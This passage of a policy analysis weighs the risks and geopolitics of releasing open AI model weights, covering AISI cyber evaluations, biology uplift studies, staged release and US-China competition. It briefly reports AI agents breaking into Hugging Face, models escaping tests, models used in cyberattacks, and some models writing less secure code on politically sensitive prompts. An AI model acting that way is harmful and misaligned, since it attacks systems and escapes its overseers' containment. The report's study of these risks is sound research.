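Amodei wants to slow the followers as well, through the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation that he called for in July. He thinks China can't build stronger models than the United States without American chips. If the controls worked, they would protect the American lead during a slowdown, but smuggling already weakens them, and Reuters points out that distillation lets Chinese developers get more from the chips they have.

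The objection applies equally to closed followers, since a Chinese company could overtake American developers without releasing anything. Open release creates a separate problem for speed limits. If a model that can automate AI research becomes public, anyone with enough chips can use it to do so, including people no regulator is watching.

### Evidence that would separate the three claims

To find out how much open release speeds up research, researchers could study what happens when a developer stops releasing its models' weights. Xu and colleagues note that Meta released its Llama weights widely through 2025 but kept those of its 2026 model, Muse Spark, private. Habibi's method could show whether researchers who had relied on Llama became less productive or moved to Qwen. If they moved without losing much time, no single developer's releases matter much, although open release as a whole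 still could. Closed developers could also disclose which published techniques they use, perhaps after a delay so that competitors learn less from the disclosure.

If cheap copies discourage investment, closed developers should respond to an unexpectedly strong open release by cutting their prices and then their training budgets. If close followers make leaders hurry, training budgets should hold steady or grow, but developers should release models sooner after training and give safety teams fewer days to test each one. Companies know all these dates and figures and could give them to an independent auditor, who could compare their response to Kimi K3 with their response to an equally strong closed model. If the responses were the same, the pressure would come from competition in general rather than from open weights.

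A laboratory could measure distillation's contribution more directly with an experiment. It would take an open model that has finished only its initial training and complete the training twice with the same computing power, once with answers from a leading closed model and once without. It would need the closed developer's permission and would have to test both versions on private tasks. If the version trained without those answers were only slightly worse, Washington's explanation for China's progress would look doubtful. If it were much worse, the result would support that explanation and also suggest that followers couldn't get far ahead of leaders who slowed down.

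## Whether releasing strong weights adds to the danger

Published weights can't be taken back, but releasing them adds to the danger only if it helps people do harm they couldn't otherwise do. Attackers can already use closed models, older open models, search engines and ordinary hacking tools. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a release adds beyond what these already make possible.

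The evidence is strongest for hacking, where open models match the best closed ones after about four to seven months. It is thin for biological weapons, where researchers can test what a model knows but rarely what people would manage to do with it.

### How to count added risk

Marginal risk became a central idea in February 2024, when Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Earlier studies had often shown that an open model could help with a harmful task but had not checked whether a person with a search engine could do it just as well. Kapoor and colleagues wanted researchers to make that comparison and account for existing defences.

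In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, took the same approach. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. Open models were much weaker then, so its finding is a poor guide to today's models.

In principle, the calculation is a subtraction:

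marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

A release can reduce the danger if it helps defenders more than attackers. How much danger it adds also depends on what people could already do before the release, which changes every few months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when each looks acceptable. For example, if each release raises the risk by 5% over the level after the previous one, ten releases make it 1.05^10 ≈ 1.63 times as high.

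Comparisons with closed models should consider how much help a closed model will give an attacker with its safeguards on. People who download an open model can remove its safeguards, so an open model that is somewhat weaker than the best closed one may still be more useful to a criminal.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work at Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, propose basing the amount of testing on how far a model is below or above the closed frontier. A model well below it would need only simple checks, while one above it would go through an outside audit. They want developers to test how capable a skilled team could make the model by training it further.

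Z.ai's models are good evidence that releasing strong weights can add to the danger. The company built GLM-5.3, its August model, on the same base as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, and all of the improvement came from further training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting security flaws. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company writes that this ability "developed faster than we expected". Anyone who had GLM-5.2 and could match Z.ai's training could have achieved the same improvement. Some governments could match that training, though few criminals could.

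### How far behind open models are at hacking

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public analysis of the gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website. The easiest would suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest require ten years' experience. AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network takes 32 steps in sequence, for which AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours.

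| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline figure of a four-to-seven-month lag is for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

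Other estimates are similar. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimated from 291 tasks that open models were 5.7 months behind.

AISI is less confident in its result on the simulated network than in its result on short tasks. It has only a few such networks, and when a model gets stuck, AISI can't tell whether the model lacks the hacking skill or can't keep track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated their abilities.

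A more serious limit was that both open models were catching up with closed models from before April 2026. That month, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the study couldn't show how soon open models would match those two models.

Open-weight models at first looked well behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI also tested the models on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes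 had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards for the test, but didn't need to do this for K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Moonshot's next model closed much of that distance. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which dates from June, and neither completed the hardest network. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same, while the hacking ability of models that anyone can download has risen.

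### What the lag gives defenders

A lag of four to seven months gives defenders that long to use a closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download a model of similar ability. Defenders can also keep using newer closed models after that. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the newest closed model can handle tasks between 2^(4/4.7) = 1.8 and 2^(7/4.7) = 2.8 times as long as the best open one can. The advantage may be larger, because newer models have beaten the trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

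Defenders need much of the time for things other than finding flaws. Suppose a software company gets a new closed model a month after its release, spends a month searching its product for flaws, and takes six weeks to write and test the repairs. If open models lag closed ones by four months, its customers have two weeks to install the repairs. If the lag is seven months, they have three and a half months. A hospital that can restart its systems only a few times a year would probably miss the two-week deadline but might meet the longer one.

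Companies with early access to a closed model have a longer window. Anthropic gave selected companies Mythos Preview in April. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, those companies had about seven months before K3.1 Pro's weights were public. A small firm that had to wait for a closed model to go on general sale had less time, and probably fewer people to make use of it.

Attackers also gain from low prices. At July's list prices, one full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. DeepSeek has since raised V4-Pro's price. An attacker with a cheap model can afford many failures. Kimi K3 completed the network in one run out of ten. If each new attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%.

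Real attempts are not independent, because a defender who notices the first few will block the rest. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access. The organisations that run such networks are the least likely to use the months of warning.

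### Documented misuse

Most published cases of AI-assisted hacking involve closed models. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. Counting known cases would make open models look safer than they are, because developers of closed models can monitor their own services and report what they find, but nobody can monitor a model running on an attacker's own machine.

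In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described a rare case involving an open model. Malware called LAMEHUG, which the team linked with moderate confidence to Russian military hackers, used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write the commands for collecting documents from infected computers. The marginal risk was small because any competent programmer could have written those commands. The malware also used a copy of Qwen hosted by Hugging Face, which could have cut off access.

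The clearest harm so far comes from open image generators rather than language models. People have used these generators to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and Kapoor and colleagues saw a distinct added risk there in 2024.

Even when an attack is well documented, AI's contribution may be unclear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most evidence comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, which are seldom enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a catastrophe as proof of safety. They are right that the models are changing too fast for the past to be reassuring. Still, advocates of restrictions can't yet point to a major attack that depended on an open model.

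### Why biology is harder to judge

Models do very well on written tests of biology. OpenAI's o3, a closed model, beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures in virology. Open models do nearly as well. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on troubleshooting and on practical knowledge usually learned in a laboratory. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models were within five points of the estimated score of a human expert.

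These results support both sides. Releasing gpt-oss-120b added little by itself because similar open models were already available. But earlier developers could have said much the same about their own models, and together those models had made near-expert advice available to the public.

Even with good advice, people who wanted to make a weapon would still have to obtain equipment and controlled materials and carry out difficult procedures. Researchers run uplift studies to find out how much AI helps, comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, but they were small and the models are now out of date. A newer study used models without the relevant safeguards and found that they helped substantially. For legal and safety reasons, researchers mostly set harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and they hold back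 some results.

Uplift studies of this kind measure the danger of AI in general. To isolate the effect of open release, researchers would also have to compare an open model with a closed one with working safeguards.

Withholding the weights of general models would also not restrict access to specialised biological software. In one survey of such tools, 23% of the best-performing ones had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of these high-risk tools were fully open source. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. General models make these tools easier for beginners to use, so the two risks are linked, but it is unclear how much easier.

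### The risks of keeping weights private

Defenders use open models too. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it published a list of 2,436 security flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The list is a benefit if the volunteers who maintain those projects can fix the flaws, about nine per project, before someone with the same model finds them. Safety researchers also need weights, and AISI's Model Transparency team works with model weights.

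The July break-in at Hugging Face supports the case for open models in two ways. OpenAI's agents ran on closed models, which shows that keeping weights private does not prevent serious incidents. The defenders also needed open models to analyse the attack.

But the break-in doesn't show that publishing the same weights would have been harmless. OpenAI could shut down its agents and change how it tests them. If the model had been public, anyone could have run it with weaker containment or none. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of the risks of open release because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That describes the evidence fairly, but most of the models that have escaped from tests so far are closed, so there has been little chance to observe what happens when an open one escapes.

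Relying on a few closed suppliers is also risky. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists fewer single points of failure among the safety benefits of open models. While Anthropic had Fable 5 suspended in June, a security team that depended on the model would have had to respond to any attack without its main tool.

When a popular model has a flaw, a closed developer can fix it for every customer at once, but an open developer can only publish a new version, which users may not install. Hospitals and banks would be safest with access to both open and closed models.

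### Release that depends on the risk

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as evidence of its safety allows. Most models would stay freely available. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but was still useful to science, developers would give its weights only to researchers whose identity and security they had checked, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with patients' data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sealed environment without being able to copy it.

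Government safety institutes would set the thresholds and publish the tests, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. At present each company decides for itself. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic put its Opus 4 model under extra safeguards because it might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure a model's ability to help make weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

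Tse and colleagues turn the idea into three zones. Developers would release green-zone models in full, release yellow-zone models in stages or to approved users, and suspend the release of red-zone models. They would judge a model by its abilities, but also by who could get it, where people would run it, and how well society could cope with the damage. A model that is too dangerous today could therefore move to a lower zone once, for example, companies that make DNA to order check every request.

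Z.ai tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on August 14 the company announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, and would let selected security partners use it first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety publicly as a reason for such a delay.

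Two weeks is long enough to find serious problems but too short to repair much of the world's software. Z.ai's vetting stopped mattering once it published the weights. A staged release protects people only if the developer is willing to stop at one of the stages. Unlike Z.ai, OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

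The US government's testing framework of August 2026 initially did not cover open models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the unpublished framework covers only closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks. Participation is voluntary, and developers who take part give the government 30 days to review a model before release. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as applying to American companies' open models. Fortune (2026) noted that the framework also seems to exclude the models that worry Washington most, which come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

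If the concern is that released weights cannot be recalled, it makes little sense to exempt open models from the framework, and officials seem to have recognized this. On the day they showed companies the framework, they said they were considering extending it to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

A voluntary scheme might not attract Chinese developers, but testers don't always need a developer's help. Because Moonshot had already opened its API, UK AISI and CAISI could publish their results on Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before the weights came out, but only Moonshot could have acted on those results.

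### Findings that should change minds

For biology, the most useful study would randomly assign volunteers doing harmless laboratory tasks to three groups: one with only the internet, one with the internet and a closed model as its developer sells it, and one with the internet and an open model that never refuses. The difference between the last two groups would estimate what open release adds. If the volunteers with the open model did far better, supporters of release would have to accept limits at least for models with strong biological skills. If several large trials found no difference, Amodei and others who want caution could no longer use biology as their most frightening example.

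The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November is a natural test of whether releasing strong weights adds to hacking. Security companies could track attacks on flaws that such a model can exploit but older models can't, and compare them before and after the release. If those attacks rose sharply and others didn't, supporters of release would find it hard to explain away. If several strong releases passed without such a rise, critics should conclude that defenders are using the lag well or that attackers already had what they needed. Police could also report which models they find on computers seized from hackers, which is evidence that no developer has.

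Better safeguards could also win over some critics. Removing dangerous material from the training data works about ten times better against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though the model may lose some useful abilities. Tse and colleagues write that such a model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it later. If well-funded teams spent months trying to restore the missing skills in a frontier model and failed, the case for withholding its weights would be much weaker. However, somebody would have to pay for that work, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes companies' incentives to do it as limited.

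## What China gains from leading in open models, and how the United States has responded

Chinese companies make most of the heavily used open models, and many American officials worry that this gives China power over the models' users. It isn't obvious how it would, since an American company can download a Chinese model for free and run it without any contact with the developer.

People who think China benefits usually mean one of five gains: sales of cloud services and chips, control of technical standards, political influence through the models' answers, goodwill abroad, and industrial data that improves later models. There is some evidence of sales and goodwill, but much less evidence that foreign users have come to depend on China.

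### Why Chinese companies give their models away

The companies that release the models have their own reasons for doing so, separate from Beijing's aims. Stanford HAI found more than a dozen Chinese organisations developing strong open models in December 2025, including technology giants such as Alibaba and Tencent, start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai, and non-profit laboratories. Alibaba has its own cloud and can maintain a large family of models, while the start-ups put their limited computing power into a single flagship model.

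Chinese AI companies also compete for users, which helps explain why their licences became looser. In 2024, Alibaba allowed only research use of some Qwen2.5 models, and DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. In 2025, both companies released better models under licences that let people do almost anything with them. Stanford HAI concludes that government support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but was not the only cause.

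*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution in India, gives five possible explanations, which can all be true at once.

| Explanation | Evidence offered for it |
|---|---|
| Training costs less in China | DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 to train R1; the investor Kai-Fu Lee says Chinese companies spend less than a tenth of what the top American ones do |
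| Prestige | Xi Jinping announced a 29-country body for AI cooperation in July 2026 |
| Free models weaken American rivals | A free model that is good enough limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge |
| China can absorb the cost | Provincial governments pay 20% to 50% of some developers' cloud bills for training |
| Free models create demand for infrastructure | Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to September 2025 |

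Low cost is the weakest of the five. DeepSeek's $294,000 figure covers the training that turned an existing base model into R1 but excludes the cost of the base model. Kotasthane and colleagues also estimate that training a leading open model in 2026 costs about $200 million, a large sum to spend on a model that is then released for free.

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has been frank about the commercial reasons for releasing open models. In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, he said that it would probably be irrational for a company with a leading model to release it openly, and that laggards might do so "to stir things up". After Moonshot released Kimi K2 as an open model in 2025, he described the decision as a mix of belief and market strategy. He said openness would not improve the base model but could bring in customers, such as a start-up that wanted to build a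 legal agent on K2.

Some people also suggest that Chinese companies release their models because American export controls leave them without enough chips to serve the models themselves. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this because Alibaba, which has the most computing power in China, also releases the most open models, and because Chinese cloud providers have had idle capacity. But Alibaba's behaviour shows only that a company can have other reasons for openness. Moonshot did run short of computing power after it launched Kimi K3, and Scientific American points out that releasing the weights could spread the model far beyond the company's own machines. For a small developer, a shortage of chips is still a plausible part of the explanation.

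Most of these reasons apply to a company rather than a government. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the Chinese state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, and think officials saw the diplomatic value of open models only after the world reacted to R1. China could still gain from a strategy that its government didn't design.

### Two feedback loops

In *Two Loops*, Luong details how open models could strengthen China. In the first loop, which is familiar from software, people adapt a model and their improvements attract more users. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, turned one of Alibaba's Qwen models into a small video-captioning tool that topped a ranking of Hugging Face downloads in late 2025. ByteDance didn't have to train a base model, and newer companies can use the same approach to attract engineers and investors by releasing something popular.

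In the second loop, a manufacturer installs a small model to inspect its products. The factory's cameras and machines then produce data that isn't available on the web, and developers use it to train a better model, which more factories install. China has the world's largest manufacturing base, and small models don't need the most advanced chips. Luong therefore thinks American export controls, which target the training of frontier models, barely affect this loop.

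The weak point is that the data may not get back to the developers. If a factory runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the data stays there unless the factory shares or sells it. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where cameras and AI reduced equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. The factory gained, but the example doesn't show whether any model developer did. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". The government is trying to fix this by funding shared datasets and letting companies count data as an asset in their accounts.

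Even if the second loop works well, it doesn't depend on foreigners using the models. If Alibaba licensed Qwen only to Chinese manufacturers, their data would be just as useful. A car maker in Ohio that downloads Qwen sends nothing back to China, and can use its own data to improve its copy. Luong's argument is a good reason for the United States to put AI to work in its factories, but a much weaker reason to worry about Americans downloading Chinese models.

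China doesn't clearly lead in everyday use of AI either. Luong cites Microsoft's estimate that 16.3% of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, although Microsoft's data on China was less complete. In December 2025, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek's own chatbot had 451 million. These counts exclude use of DeepSeek's models through other companies.

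### Cloud services and chips

A free model can also advertise paid products. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, Sharma (2026) describes Qwen as a way to draw customers to Alibaba's cloud, where AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year of infrastructure spending. This fits Jamison and Yu's finding that Alibaba was the only one of four major open developers with a clear short-term return from openness. But we can't tell from the growth of Alibaba's cloud how many of its new customers are foreign, or how many came because of Qwen. Foreign companies can also run Qwen on Amazon's cloud.

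Licences are a more direct way to make money. Moonshot lets most people use Kimi K3 for free but requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Goldman Sachs thinks Chinese developers could charge cloud platforms for hosting their weights, according to *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026). Moonshot would then earn something even when an American company ran its model on American chips. Its revenue from its own API has reportedly tripled since it released K3, according to Sharma, though many of those customers may have wanted a better model and would have paid for a closed one.

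Sharma also thinks Chinese models could eventually help sell Chinese chips. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model in an unusual data format, which the company said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. When DeepSeek released its next major model in the spring of 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. If engineers keep writing software to run these models on Chinese chips, the chips will become easier to use and more attractive to buyers. Nvidia benefits in a similar way because so many developers have built on CUDA, its programming software.

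That has not happened yet. Sharma notes that engineers can move a Chinese model to American chips in days, so people who use the model don't need Chinese hardware. Buyers may also face political pressure. In 2025, Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, but withdrew the announcement within a day, after the United States objected.

### Standards, censorship and goodwill

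Chinese developers have influenced how others design models, but this gives them less power than controlling a standard would. Huawei has declared more patents essential to 5G, the current mobile network standard, than any other company, so other manufacturers can't easily avoid dealing with it. DeepSeek has no comparable leverage over Thinking Machines, which copied DeepSeek's router design for free and can stop using it at any time.

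Luong worries that this could change if developers around the world usually start from Chinese models, because the makers of those models would then shape data formats and security features. China's internet regulator has also published a framework for AI standards that emphasizes the risks of open models. Luong wants American agencies to work on rival standards before habits become fixed. So far, though, one of the field's most important open standards, the Model Context Protocol for connecting models to tools, has come from Anthropic.

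Political bias is harder to avoid than data collection, because it is in the model's weights and remains when the model runs on an American server. Luong notes that Chinese models may censor topics to comply with Chinese rules. Such censorship matters little to a company answering questions about holiday bookings, but it could matter a lot to a school or a news service. None of this shows that the models have changed anyone's political views.

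Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises a congressional report. This could affect ordinary businesses. The developers may not have intended it, since training a model to avoid certain subjects can have side effects. Users can retrain the model, but they have to notice the problem first.

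Goodwill is the gain Chinese officials talk about most openly. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua, presents Kimi K3 and its rivals as a way to bridge the world's "intelligence gap" and accuses Western companies of creating an oligopoly. Xi's new cooperation body comes with 5,000 training places for people from developing countries.

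The United States wants the same kind of influence. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, by Owen Daniels and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's CSET, compares the two governments' AI action plans and finds that both call for open models. Daniels and Dohmen see open models as an important source of soft power, or influence through attraction rather than force. To counter China's soft power, they recommend more support for American open models, changes to export controls, and incentives for companies to use permissive licences.

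Chinese models do appeal to people abroad. Sharma quotes a description of them from Malaysia as "something you can control", which people don't usually say of closed American models. But developers in Southeast Asia have deliberately built their main regional models on a mixture of American and Chinese ones, so that neither country can cut them off.

### The comparison with Huawei

Americans who worry about dependence on Chinese models often compare them to telecom equipment. The Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE sold network equipment worldwide at low prices, and the Chinese state lent customers money to buy it. In 2006, ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions there grew more than tenfold in five years, but the government lost so much bargaining power that it had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. Small American carriers bought Chinese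 equipment too. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove it, but the approved cost later rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished.

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China argue that Chinese open models will be even harder to remove than telecom equipment, because people can copy them, rename them and build them into other products. When the chairmen published their report in November 2026, the committees had spent seven months investigating American companies that use these models. Anysphere, for example, built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

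But the committees' findings at the other two companies make the comparison look weaker. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer. The committees acknowledge that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

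DoorDash said that one model, which it had embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months to replace, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A carrier with Huawei equipment on its towers can't switch that quickly. DoorDash has also spent at least $125,000 (25 × $5,000) running these models, and that money went to the suppliers of computing power, which are often American companies.

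Sharma has a better version of the comparison. A country that adopts a Chinese model can keep it forever, but will want the next one, and only the developer can supply that. Each fine-tuned copy, tool and trained engineer also makes it a little harder to leave. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan, and has launched an Arabic language model together with a cloud region in Egypt. Sharma thinks this is how a free model could lead to lasting dependence, even if nobody ever finds a hidden flaw in the weights. (No one has publicly confirmed that China used Huawei's equipment to spy, either.)

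Sharma calls the dependence "shallow" for now, because a ministry could still switch to an American model within months. The history of Llama suggests it could stay shallow. Chinese developers started with Llama, but that gave the United States no lasting hold over them, and they soon had better models of their own. A ministry in a poor country would lack the money and expert staff that Alibaba and DeepSeek had, but it would only need to find another open model that was good enough, not train its own.

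### From the ATOM Project to restrictions

The first prominent American response was the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), Lambert's campaign for American laboratories that can produce competitive open models. It drew attention to Chinese models' lead over American ones in downloads, which they had gained by August 2025. If researchers and start-ups need strong models they can modify, and mostly Chinese companies provide them, restricting Chinese models without offering a replacement would hurt Americans first.

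The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan also supported open models and proposed marketplaces where researchers could get computing power. OpenAI released gpt-oss, and Nvidia followed with Nemotron 3. But Meta began keeping its best models private, partly because Chinese companies had learned so much from Llama. In March 2026, Luong judged that no American effort matched the scale or coordination of China's.

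After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the debate turned to restrictions. According to Sharma, the administration was reportedly considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which would require American companies to get a licence before supplying it with certain technology. It was also reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said sanctions were "on the table". Seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, citing the cost of removing Huawei's equipment.

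The Entity List would have done little to stop Americans from using K3. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, and 17 months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, then probably the best open model in the world. Americans could still download it. Liability for hosts would have had more effect, but mainly on American companies. Small firms that rely on a host would have lost access, while large ones could still have downloaded the weights and run them privately.

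Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies opposed broad restrictions in their open letter of July 24. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be legal, and notes that all the restrictions Congress has enacted apply to the government's own purchases. The defence act of December 2025, for example, gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

The administration took the same approach with civilian agencies. In an order also dated July 24 but not published until October, the Department of Homeland Security told them to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers products that other companies developed with DeepSeek's. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order doesn't apply to national security systems. Experts said in The Star's *Washington’s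 DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) that it could still affect private companies. A software firm that sells to both the government and businesses may find it easier to drop DeepSeek than to maintain two versions of its product.

In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Congress was also advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026). But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation.

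### New measures in November

On November 16, the Commerce Department closed a gap in its chip controls with a rule that took effect immediately. Chinese companies can't buy the most advanced American chips, but they had been renting them in other countries. Foreign data centres serving companies in China must now identify who is using their chips (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Sellers also face extra licensing requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

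The chip rule does nothing about models people have already downloaded, but it could affect China's position more than a purchasing ban would. Foreign users are most likely to depend on Chinese developers for their next models, which will be harder to train if those developers can't rent enough chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes the rule as part of broader pressure on Chinese developers, since American AI companies are also cracking down on the tactics they use.

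The House committees released their report four days later, with 12 recommendations. They want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, from contractors' work for the government and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. They also want a standard for recording where a model came from, and a list of the AI components in each product, which would have revealed the origin of Cursor's model. These disclosure rules make sense even if the danger is exaggerated, because a company can't plan to replace a model it doesn't know it is using.

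The committees also call for a national effort to build American open models, much as the ATOM Project does. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo, released less than two weeks later, is a stronger American option. If American companies keep releasing models that good, many businesses could stop using Chinese models even without a ban.

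### Signs of real influence

Download counts are not enough to measure how much China gains, because they don't show what users do after downloading a model. Alibaba could publish how many foreign companies started with a free Qwen model and later bought Alibaba's cloud services. Researchers could then compare those companies with similar ones that started with Llama or gpt-oss. If the Qwen users were no more likely to become Alibaba customers, the free model would be doing little to attract business.

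The best evidence that open models help China sell chips would be a foreign buyer that could get Nvidia's chips at a similar price but chose Huawei's because Chinese models ran better on them. The best evidence that open models spread Chinese standards would be foreign governments writing Chinese formats or testing methods into their rules, so that even companies using American models had to follow them.

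Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is a test of how much large hosts depend on the company, because they have to negotiate with it or stop offering the model. If most of them pay and keep paying as the price rises, Moonshot has real power over them, but it has very little if they switch their customers to Ergo or another open model within a few weeks.

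## Whether strong weights will go on being released

A host can replace Moonshot's models only if other companies keep publishing good ones, and few do. In early December 2026, Moonshot had the best open model and Amazon had the best American one. Most of the other open models near the top came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and a handful of American companies. Any of these companies can keep its next model private, and the Chinese ones may soon need a government licence to publish.

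### Companies that have already changed course

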